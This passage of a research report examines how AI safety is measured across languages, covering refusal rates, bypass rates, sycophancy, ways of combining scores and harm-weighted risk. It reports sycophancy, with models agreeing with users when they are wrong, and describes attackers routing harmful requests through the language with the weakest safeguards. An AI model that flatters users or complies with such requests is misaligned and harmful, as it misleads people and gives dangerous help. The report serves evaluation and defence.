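In the third row, the model refuses less often in B, which makes its safeguards look much weaker there. Its attack success rate is also lower in B, which makes it look safer, although it would become more dangerous if its command of the language improved. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that a lower refusal rate is not itself evidence that more harmful answers got through. The drop reported in *LSR* is in refusals, so the share of harmful answers may have risen by less.

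Studies treat incoherent or off-topic answers differently. *PowerBench* specifies that vague or off-topic text counts as a refusal, and it left two models out of one comparison because their Swahili was unusable. *Minionese* (2026), a test of three small models in 18 languages, drops incoherent answers before calculating the attack success rate. It dropped almost none, and concludes that the differences between languages reflect real safety failures. But its filter checks only an answer's language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would pass.

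When a small model gives a harmless answer, it has often misunderstood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten tool-using models in seven languages. Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, misunderstanding accounted for 20 to 46% of the harmless answers to translated requests, depending on the language. Another 7 to 29% were generic answers, some of which may have been indirect refusals. Larger and closed models refused more often than the small ones in all seven languages.

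*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with human grading. The study tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most models refused less and gave more harmful answers outside English. In Yoruba, much of the models' apparent safety came from failing to understand the requests, which limited their engagement more than safety training did.

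Automatic graders add to the uncertainty. For *TukaBench* (2026), three native speakers labeled 50 answers per model in each of several African languages. An LLM judge agreed with their majority on 82% of GPT-5.2's answers in Swahili but only 50% in Amharic. Length limits can also distort comparisons between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* notes that cutting answers off biases harm scores downward. Answers reach the limit sooner in languages whose words models split into more pieces.

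### Counting only requests that were safe in English

Some researchers take only the requests that a model answered safely in English and measure how many get an unsafe answer in translation. This "bypass rate" is useful to people defending a system because it shows how often an attacker who fails in English could succeed by switching languages, but it does not show that the model is less safe in the other language.

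In this invented example, a model answers 100 harmful requests once in each language:

| Number of requests | Safe in B | Unsafe in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The unsafe rate is 20% in both languages. But of the 80 requests answered safely in English, 10 got an unsafe answer in language B, so the bypass rate is 12.5%. Likewise, 10 of the 80 requests answered safely in B got an unsafe answer in English. The bypass rate from English to B is above zero because it excludes every request that failed in English, and the remaining requests can only stay safe or become unsafe in B.

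The difference between the overall rates uses both kinds of change:

unsafe rate in B − unsafe rate in English = (requests unsafe only in B − requests unsafe only in English) / all requests

Here it is (10 − 10)/100, or zero.

A bypass rate can be positive even without a second language, because models often answer the same request differently each time. If every request had a 20% chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt, 20% of the requests answered safely in English would get an unsafe answer when asked again in English. Researchers can measure this baseline by running the English requests twice, and only the part of the bypass rate above it is evidence about translation.

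The choice of measure can also change which model looks safest. Suppose that three models each answer 100 requests in both languages:

| Invented example | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in B | Unsafe only in B | Bypass rate | Change from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 25 | 40 | 20 | 20/75 = 27% | +15 points |
| Model Y | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30/90 = 33% | +20 points |
| Model Z | 35 | 35 | 20 | 20/65 = 31% | 0 points |

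Model Y has the lowest unsafe rate in B, model X has the lowest bypass rate, and model Z has the smallest change. Y is the best choice for a buyer whose customers speak only B, even though it looks worst on the other two measures. Z's lack of a gap doesn't help that buyer, because Z is less safe than Y in both languages.

Selecting only requests that got safe answers in English doesn't explain all the conflicting results. Welo Data's increases of 6 to 25 points are in overall unsafe rates, which don't depend on this selection. Its separate claim that translation can often turn an English refusal into an unsafe answer does need a baseline. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the selection makes no difference for Llama 3.1 8B because all 75 English answers were safe.

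The number of attempts also affects the measured rate. If a model has a 5% chance of answering unsafely on each attempt, and a test counts a request as unsafe after any failure in five attempts, the measured rate will be about 23%. That is a fair measure of the risk from a persistent attacker, but it can be compared with the English rate only if English also gets five attempts. The 79% figure for GPT-4 is based on four attempts per request, one in each low-resource language, so comparing it with one attempt in English would exaggerate the effect of language. Averaging the results across attempts avoids this problem.

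### Agreeing with the user

Besides complying with harmful requests, a model can cause harm through sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, on topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities.

The researchers avoided the problem of incoherent answers by not asking the models to write any. They wrote two answers to each prompt, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or declining, and measured which answer the model considered more likely. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score of an answer is:

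score = average over its tokens of log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

An agreeing answer counted as sycophantic if it had the higher score. All six models were more sycophantic in a group of five languages nearly absent from this kind of training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 points for Sarvam-M, an Indian model.

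From high-resource to other low-resource languages, however, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose by only 0.8 points, and Sarvam-M's fell by 1.0. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training that covered those languages. If they are right, a developer can close the gap for a language by including it in training, but the benefit doesn't extend to languages left out.

Some of the gap could come from weak language skills rather than a tendency to agree. A model that can't read a language and picks answers at random will choose the agreeing one half the time. If it chooses the agreeing answer 30% of the time in Spanish, its sycophancy rate will seem to rise by 20 points in the language it can't read. This would also explain why Qwen2.5 7B's gap was almost the same for neutral topics (18.2 points) as for safety-critical ones (19.8 points). Random choice can't explain the rates above 70% that several models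 reached on safety-critical topics, but the wording of the prepared answers could, for example if the agreeing ones used more common words.

The study shows that safety training can have uneven effects across languages, but it tested which of two prepared answers models preferred rather than what they would write to a user. In a follow-up, native speakers could grade answers written by the larger commercial models.

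### What developers report

Developers sometimes publish their own results by language. For *Command A* (2025), the Canadian company Cohere tested its model in nine languages on the same requests about misinformation, violence and hate. It also tested over-refusal with harmless requests, which annotators translated and supplemented with more natural ones. Among the models it compared in Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean and Arabic, any model that did better on one measure did worse on the other.

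The report on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Chinese model, covers 50 languages but combines the two kinds of behavior in one score. A safe and helpful answer earns five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. A model that refuses every question therefore scores 80%. Consider two other models:

| Invented example | Safe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 82% |
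| Permissive model | 82% | 0% | 18% | 82% |

The permissive model gives almost twice as many unsafe answers for the same score. DeepSeek calls a language high-risk for a model if the score falls below 60%, but a model's unsafe rate could rise considerably while its score stayed above 60%.

*AIR-BENCH Live* covers more recent models, but a safety score of 1.00 doesn't show whether a model refuses harmless requests more often in some languages. This is a realistic concern because the closed models in ROK-FORTRESS refused more harmless requests in Korean than in English.

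More safety training doesn't always increase over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested open models on harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. After multilingual safety training, Apertus refused 6.2% of these requests in English, down from 20.8%. The rates for Olmo and Llama barely changed.

### Widely spoken languages and the rest

There is good evidence that merely translating a harmful request into a widely spoken language no longer weakens the leading closed models' refusals much. The repeat of MultiJail and *AIR-BENCH Live* both support this, and the English reversal and the lower risk scores in Korean suggest that some models are now more cautious outside English. The evidence covers plain requests better than longer conversations or requests with local content.

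Open models need separate testing, even in major languages. Refusals fell from 94% to 74% in Turkish, and five open models in ROK-FORTRESS answered plain harmful requests more often in Korean than in English. In the joint test, two open models stayed fairly close to their English results in every language, so the severity of the problem varies between models.

For most languages, nobody knows whether the leading models' refusals hold up. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum adds that tests for the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English.

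Welo Data's study covers 78 languages, a large increase, but it relied on an automated grader and on machine translations, of which only a sample was checked. Welo Data reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but doesn't give figures for each language. To learn whether a leading model is less safe in Igala, researchers would need Igala speakers to check the requests and to separate refusals from misunderstandings and harmful answers. They would also need to run each request several times in both Igala and English.

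## Whether one number can summarise performance across cultures

A company that wants one model for all its markets can't easily choose from a table with 42 scores for each candidate. It needs a ranking, which usually comes from reducing each model's scores to a single number, and the choice of formula can determine which model ranks first.

### One set of scores, three winners

Suppose that three systems take the same test in three languages, where 1 is a perfect score.

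| Invented scores | Language A (1,000 million speakers) | Language B (100 million) | Language C (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| System Y | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| System Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The simplest summaries are the plain average over languages, the worst score, and the gap between the best and worst scores. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a family of averages that can also take account of how many people speak each language:

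u_l = performance in language l / best possible performance

d_l = n_l^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

M_τ = sum of d_l × u_l over all languages

Here u_l is the system's utility in language l, n_l is the number of speakers, and d_l is the language's weight. When τ = 0, every language has the same weight, so M_0 is the plain average. When τ = 1, every speaker has the same weight.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, describes how unevenly a system's performance is spread over languages. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed it for this purpose, and Song, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *GlobalBench*, give the formula. With the n scores in order from the lowest, y_1, to the highest, y_n:

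G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × (n·y_1 + (n − 1)·y_2 + … + 1·y_n) / (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n)]

G is 0 when all the scores are equal and close to 1 when a system works in only one language out of many. For system X, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.70 + 0.95 = 3.55 and the plain sum is 2.05, so G = (4 − 2 × 3.55/2.05)/3 = 0.18.

| | Speaker-weighted average (M_1) | Plain average (M_0) | Worst score | Gap | Gini coefficient |
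|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **0.92** | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Y | 0.84 | **0.78** | **0.70** | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0** | **0** |

X comes first if all speakers count equally, while Y comes first if all languages count equally or if only the worst score matters. Z comes first on both measures of equality, even though it does worse than Y in every language.

Each formula contains a judgment about whose performance counts. Replacing X with Y would lower the score by 0.10 for each speaker of A and raise it by 0.10 for each speaker of B and 0.30 for each speaker of C. Multiplying these changes by the number of speakers in millions gives a loss of 100 and a total gain of 13, so the speaker-weighted average falls. The plain average rises because it gives one speaker of C as much weight as 100 speakers of A. Ranking systems by their worst score can be more extreme.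 A system that scored 0.71 in all three languages would rank above Y, although a billion speakers of A would each lose 0.14 so that 10 million speakers of C could each gain 0.01.

Choosing a compromise value of τ is also a judgment. Song and colleagues use τ = 0.4 to balance speakers against languages when they list the languages that most need better technology. With that value, X would score 0.83 and Y 0.82. The two tie at a τ of about 0.36, and with τ = 0.3 Y would score higher.

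The exponent also changes which languages a developer should work on next. Blasi and colleagues found that Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish rank near the top when speakers count equally. At intermediate values, priority shifts to languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. At values close to zero, it shifts to the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

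### Untested languages and uncounted speakers

*GlobalBench* collects results on many language tasks, including finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text. On that task, the best results for each language gave a score of 0.45 when weighted by number of speakers and 0.007 when every language counted equally. The results covered 60 languages, and the other 6,600 or so counted as zero, so even perfect systems in all 60 would have scored only 0.009 on the second measure. Both scores imply an average of about 0.75 in the languages covered, so the 0.007 reflects missing languages far more than poor performance.

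Counting an untested language as zero is cautious, but the score can then rise when somebody publishes a new test set, even if the technology has not changed. Leaving untested languages out tends to inflate the score, since the tested ones tend to be better served.

Speaker counts are also an imperfect way to weight languages. For a study of India's 22 official languages and English, Khanuja and colleagues added up first-, second- and third-language speakers. This gives Hindi 44% of the total weight and Bodo, with 1.6 million speakers, 0.1%. A person who speaks three languages counts three times, and the weights don't show whether a Bodo speaker could use the Hindi version instead. A bad system can do more harm to someone with no second language, so it would be better to count the people who depend on each language, though those figures are harder to find.

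Even the score for one language is an average over different groups of speakers. Blasi and colleagues report that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya. They also acknowledge that usefulness may not rise in a straight line with the score. If a system that scores below 0.5 is too unreliable to use, X's score of 0.40 in language C should count as zero. Its plain average then falls from 0.68 to 0.55, but its speaker-weighted average stays at 0.92.

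### What measures of inequality miss

Inequality measures exist because an average can rise while scores in weaker languages stay the same. Khanuja and colleagues warn that progress of this kind may only make the "rich richer". They prefer the Gini coefficient to the gap and the standard deviation, partly because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. But this also means that halving a system's score in every language leaves its Gini coefficient unchanged, so they report it alongside the speaker-weighted average and a measure of how efficiently the system runs.

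A further problem arises when researchers count failures instead of successes, as safety tests usually do. Take two systems, each tested in two languages:

| Invented example | Success rates | Gini of successes | Failure rates | Gini of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 98% and 90% | 0.02 | 2% and 10% | 0.33 |
| System Q | 60% and 50% | 0.05 | 40% and 50% | 0.06 |

P is more equal than Q if one compares the languages by their ratio of successes, but less equal if one uses their ratio of failures. Both descriptions are accurate, because P's speakers of the second language get right answers nearly as often as the others but get failures five times as often. The gap in points is the same for successes and failures, at 8 for P and 10 for Q.

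MultiLoKo, the test with locally written questions in 31 languages, reports both a model's average accuracy and the gap between its best and worst languages. Reporting both is useful because models with almost the same average can have very different gaps. Three models showed this on the public half of the test: Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 34.4% with a gap of 34.8 points, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 34.3% with a gap of 39.2 points, and GPT-4o averaged 34.0% with a gap of 48.8 points.

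The gap is just as hard to interpret without the average. Hupkes and Bogoychev point out that a model can achieve a small gap by doing badly everywhere. The smallest gap among the 11 models was 8 points, for a version of Qwen2.5 72B that averaged only 2.5%.

Because the gap depends only on the best and worst scores, it is sensitive to chance and to the number of languages. With 250 questions per language in the public half, a model with a true accuracy of 34% in all 31 languages would still show a gap of about 12 points by chance. The 4-point difference between the gaps of Gemini and Llama could also be chance, but GPT-4o's extra 14 points are harder to explain that way. Adding languages can widen the gap but not narrow it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a little over 5 points lower in its sixth-best language than in its best, and almost 35 points lower in its worst. A gap from a test in six languages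 therefore can't be compared with one from a test in 31.

### Performance relative to what is achievable

Raw scores also mix a model's performance with the difficulty of the test. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, try to separate them by asking how well a typical model does on the same task in the same language. They fit a statistical model to the scores:

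score = overall level + language effect + task effect + model effect + error

The first three terms give the performance potential of a language on a task, which is the score to expect from a typical model. Two measures follow:

realization ratio = actual score / performance potential

disparity = standard deviation of the ratios / average of the ratios

The calculation changes how systems X, Y and Z compare. If they are the only systems available, the potential of each language is their average score in it: 0.77 in A, 0.67 in B and 0.53 in C. Z's ratios are then 0.65, 0.75 and 0.94, and its disparity is 0.15. Z no longer looks perfectly equal across languages, because it falls furthest short in the language where the other systems do best. Y has the lowest disparity, 0.07, and X has the highest, 0.20.

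Hu and colleagues applied the method to 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 sets of tests. Higher overall performance did not always come with less disparity. GPT-4 had a higher average ratio than two much smaller models, mBERT and mT5-Base, but also more disparity. Among OpenAI's models, the newer ones did better on both measures.

Adjusting for difficulty also moved Haitian Creole from the top ten languages to 34th. It had ranked highly by average score only because it appeared in a single test that models found easy. Repeating the analysis on two other collections of tests gave similar adjusted rankings, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.79.

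The statistical model assumes that a task is equally hard in every language, apart from each language's overall level. Differential item functioning in individual questions is evidence against that assumption. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a term for each combination of language and task once enough data exist. They also found that the errors did not follow the distribution the model assumes, but the rankings barely changed when they removed outliers.

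A deeper difficulty is that a language's "potential" depends on current resources. Hu and colleagues aim for equal opportunity, in which every language reaches what those resources allow, rather than equal outcomes. If every developer has neglected a language, its potential is low, and a poor score counts as a success. A model that scores 0.81 where the potential is 0.90, and 0.405 where it is 0.45, has a ratio of 0.9 in both languages and therefore no disparity. This is a fair way to compare developers who face the same shortage of data, but people using the second language still get wrong answers more than half the time.

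### Refusing harmful requests and noticing local customs

All these formulas combine results from different languages on one kind of test. A score for performance "across cultures" often has to combine different abilities too, and a model can have some of them without the others.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests set in ten countries: France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. For each country, 450 harmful requests tested whether a model would resist attempts to get past its safeguards. Another 100 everyday requests tested whether it would notice a detail that would offend people locally or break the law. In the scenarios about bread in Türkiye, for instance, the user asks for help with something else and mentions in passing a plan to throw some bread away, which is disrespectful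 there. The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of relevant answers that recognised the problem.

The study covers 37 models. Ten are large models sold internationally, and the other 27 are local models, three for each country except the United States. These are the averages for the international ones:

| Model | Attack success rate (lower is safer) | Cultural sensitivity rate (higher is better) |
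|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Across the ten models, those that resisted harmful requests also tended to detect cultural problems, with a correlation of −0.74 between attack success and cultural sensitivity. Much of this correlation comes from Llama and Mistral, which did badly on both tests. Among the seven closed models it was −0.27, which was not statistically significant. Seven models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.85 to 0.6. But individual models can have one ability without the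 other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at detecting cultural problems but complied with 43% of the harmful requests, while Grok 4.20 complied with fewer but missed three-quarters of the cultural problems.

The attack success rates may favor Claude, because the researchers developed the harmful requests against two OpenAI models and one Google model and kept the ones that worked. Related models from those companies may share the same weaknesses.

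In some countries, models also did well on one ability and poorly on the other. South Korea had the second-highest cultural sensitivity rate, 59.8%, and the second-highest attack success rate, 52.8%. In Türkiye, both rates were below average. Because the requests differ by country, these figures can't show whether models are less safe in Korea. But a single score would give the same rating to a country where models are less culturally sensitive and a country where attacks succeed more often.

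Even cultural awareness is more than one ability. The ten models recognized the problem 83.2% of the time when asked directly about the customs involved, but 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer request. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 84.9% and 83.9% on the direct questions, so a benchmark of cultural knowledge would have ranked them about equally. With the longer requests, GPT-5.4 fell to 64.4% and Grok to 25.4%.

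### Low attack success without refusals

Among the 27 local models, the attack success rate had a correlation of −0.81 with the rate of irrelevant or incoherent answers, so models that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones. Choi and colleagues call this "comprehension-masked safety".

Some of that correlation is due to arithmetic. Every answer is harmful, irrelevant or a proper refusal, so the three rates add up to 100%. If all 27 models had properly refused 40% of the requests, the harmful and irrelevant rates would have had a correlation of −1, whatever the reason for the irrelevant answers. The figures for individual models are better evidence. The last column leaves out irrelevant answers and shows what share of the rest were harmful.

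| Local model | Harmful | Irrelevant or incoherent | Proper refusal | Harmful share of relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Kumru 2B (Türkiye) | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 32% |
| Teuken 7B (Germany) | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Param2 17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |

Attack success rate makes Param2 look safer than Sarvam, even though Param2 refused only 3% of the harmful requests and 89% of its relevant answers were harmful. Sarvam understood nearly all the requests and refused most of them. If Param2's developers improved its Hindi without improving its safeguards, its attack success rate could more than triple.

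Only four of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35% fit the pattern of giving more irrelevant answers than refusals. CroissantLLM's figures are less certain than the others because the researchers had to exclude 22% of its answers, mostly where the request was too long for the model to process. CroissantLLM and Kumru scored close to random guessing on Global-MMLU, a test of general ability, which supports the explanation for those two models.

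### Whether refusal is one thing

The strongest reason to want a single number is that many decisions require one choice about a whole system. A hospital buys one system, a regulator approves or rejects a model, and a developer keeps one of several versions. If they don't combine the scores for different cultures openly, they will still weigh them against each other when they decide, using weights that nobody else can check.

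A single number is also easier to justify if the separate scores reflect one underlying trait. There is some evidence of this for refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of safety in ten languages, found that one dimension dominated the results on MultiJail. On XSafety, the result was only just above the paper's threshold.

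Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied more models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* and reached the opposite conclusion. They analyzed 81 AI models' results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used in the HELM Safety ranking. They hid a fifth of the results and tested how well different statistical models could predict them. The best statistical model with one dimension had a prediction error of 0.32, compared with 0.26 for one with three dimensions. Those three dimensions covered direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. So an AI model that refuses direct requests may still reproduce a copyrighted song.

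The two studies may conflict because HarmBench goes beyond plain requests like those in MultiJail and reports results for a broader range of models. Refusal may be close to a single trait when similar models receive plain requests, but several traits in other cases.

Stewart and colleagues also show how averaging can hide the useful part of a result. On three of HELM's other safety tests, almost every model passed almost every question, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The overall score averages five tests, so two models that differ by 30 points on HarmBench and tie on the other four differ by only 6 points overall.

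If refusal were one trait in every language, a single refusal score for each language would make sense. But whoever uses the scores would still have to decide how much weight to give Hindi and Igala, and how much a refused request should count relative to a noticed insult. Averaging over languages also assumes that the scores share a scale, which is doubtful when a third to a half of translated questions change in relative difficulty, as Dhar and colleagues found.

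### Combining rankings instead of scores

One way to avoid weights and common scales is to rank the systems separately for each language or ability, then combine the rankings as if they were votes. In the example with three languages, Y beats X in two languages and Z in all three, so Y wins every pairwise vote. Nobody has to decide how many points in language A are worth a point in language C, although each language still counts as one vote.

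Economists have studied the limits of such methods since 1950, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.
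- No single voter always determines the result.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to AI tests, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for the resulting problems in real data, using accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters. On questions about formal logic, these were the rankings of three models:

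| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shorter output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, so majority voting gives no overall winner. Comparing models on refusal, knowledge and etiquette could produce the same kind of cycle.

Averaging each model's positions always gives a ranking, but adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 and whose speed fell between those of GPT-3.5 and the slower Claude 3 Opus. Of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place for speed, which put GPT-3.5 ahead in the overall ranking. The researchers found reversals of this kind in 44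 of 57 subjects. The realization ratio has a similar weakness, because adding a model to the comparison changes every language's potential.

These problems are less common when the voters mostly agree. Majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when there is an odd number of voters and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The three languages in the invented example meet this condition with the systems in the order X, Y, Z. In the real data, three measures of accuracy met it in 99.98% of cases. One measure of accuracy and two of efficiency met it in only 40%, although majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 81%.

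By analogy, combining refusal scores from several languages should usually cause little trouble, but combining them with etiquette scores is riskier. In experiments on 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking changed after trivial alterations. A good cross-cultural test should include languages and customs on which models differ, but including them makes its overall ranking less stable.

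Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for such problems before publishing a ranking. If majority voting is inconsistent, evaluators should check whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they can report the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, and let users choose from it. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers several voting rules so users can pick the one that fits their priorities.

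### When a single figure is defensible

A single figure is defensible when it serves a particular decision, combines scores for the same ability, and weights them according to the people the decision affects. A clinic can weight languages by how many of its patients speak each one. A general leaderboard has no specific group of users, so its weights are harder to justify. The ranking should also hold under other reasonable weights. X's lead over Y fails this test because it disappears when τ drops from 0.4 to 0.3.

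A single summary figure needs to be reported with the individual scores and their margins of error, the weights, and a list of untested languages. An attack success rate also needs the rates of irrelevant answers and over-refusal, or readers will mistake a model like Param2 for a cautious one. The definition of failure can also change which model looks best, for example when only requests that were safe in English are counted.

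For safety, a minimum score in every language is often more useful than a better average. If the three invented systems had to score at least 0.60 in every language, only Y would qualify, and the value of τ would no longer matter. Choosing the minimum is still a judgment, but people can discuss it in terms of what users of the lowest-scoring language will experience.

When an evaluation measures several abilities, an evaluator can first remove any model that another model beats on all of them. In *XL-SafetyBench*, this reduces the ten international models to three without weighting the abilities: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the published averages, Gemini comes first if resistance to harmful requests gets less than about 8% of the weight, Opus if it gets between about 8% and 59%, and Sonnet if it gets more than that. A buyer who can't name an exact weight may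 still know which of these ranges it falls in.

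## When cultural robustness is a safety property

Accuracy scores weight all errors equally, but a wrong drug dose is far more likely than bad gift advice to put someone in hospital. To measure safety, evaluators also need to know how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would catch it in time.

### Failures of quality and failures of safety

A safety measure makes the loss in the formula for error at a site depend on the harm:

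safety risk at site s = sum over question types k of (q_sk × e_sk × h_k)

Here q_sk is the share of questions at site s that are of type k, e_sk is the error rate on them, and h_k is the harm from one such error. Suppose half the questions at a site are about food and half are about doses, and a system gets 30% of the food questions and 1% of the dose questions wrong. If a dose error is 1,000 times as harmful as a food error, food errors add 0.15 to the risk and dose errors add 5. Halving the food errors would greatly improve accuracy but hardly change the risk.

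Ignorance of a regional dish is normally a quality failure rather than a safety failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, cites accuracy of 79% on questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% on questions about Ethiopia. That is a large gap in usefulness, but most of the wrong answers would only annoy people. The same ignorance becomes dangerous when a user with a peanut allergy asks whether a dish is safe to eat, so evaluators can't separate safety failures from quality failures by topic alone.

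Cultural robustness is a safety property for a particular use if a likely change of language or setting could raise the risk of serious harm above an accepted level. Someone would also have to be likely to act on a wrong answer before another person or safeguard caught the mistake. A wrong dose on an exam doesn't meet this condition because nobody would act on it. Somebody has to set the accepted level of risk before seeing the results, or it could be adjusted to fit the system's score.

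General ability is a poor substitute for a direct measure of safety. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi and colleagues also tested their ten international models on 500 Global-MMLU questions in each of ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher accuracy went with lower attack success (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Models that did unusually well in a language, given their overall accuracy, tended to be no safer in that language. However, average accuracy ranged only from 84% to 89% across languages, so a link would have been hard to detect.

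A gap between languages or cultures can become a safety matter in four ways, and each calls for a different statistic:

| Route to harm | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A misuser picks the language with the weakest safeguards | The highest rate of usable harmful answers in any language |
| An ordinary user gets a dangerous answer in the only language they speak | Dangerous errors, weighted by severity and by how many people meet them |
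| Only local people recognize the harm | The share of locally recognized harms that the usual test misses |
| A test in English underestimates a dangerous capability | The largest increase in what a user can do, in any language |

### Misuse through the weakest language

Someone who wants harmful help can write in whichever language works, using translation software if necessary. Suppose a model gives usable harmful answers to 2% of requests in each of 39 languages and to 30% in one other. The average across languages is 2.7%, but someone who finds the weak language gets usable answers to 30% of their requests.

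The 79% figure for GPT-4 from 2023 suits this purpose, because a persistent attacker might try four low-resource languages in turn. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing for misuse in more languages than for ordinary performance, because attackers can exploit a language that few customers use.

Evaluators also have to find the weakest language separately for each model. In the Stanford study, it was often English. In the governments' joint test, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points within a single category, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

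A model may not be most dangerous in the language where it refuses least, since models sometimes fail to understand harmful requests. Better language skills could remove that accidental protection, but they don't necessarily make a model more harmful. In *TukaBench*, GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer evasive ones than GPT-4o in every language tested.

Taking the worst of many results also exaggerates the problem. If the true rate were 5% in each of 40 languages, and researchers made 100 requests per language, the worst language would typically show a rate of about 10% by chance. Researchers should therefore retest the apparent worst language with new requests before reporting its rate.

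### Dangerous answers to ordinary users

A person who speaks only Hausa can't switch to English for better medical advice. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Some described emergencies, such as a child with malaria who can't drink. Another asked whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well can stop treatment after two months (the standard course lasts six).

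The researchers put the questions to five small models that can run offline on ordinary computers, and to one leading commercial model. Two fluent Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Average score, commercial model | 2.00 | 1.75 |
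| Harmful answers, five small models | 5% | 38%, or 25% after review |
| Harmful answers, commercial model | 0% | 0% |

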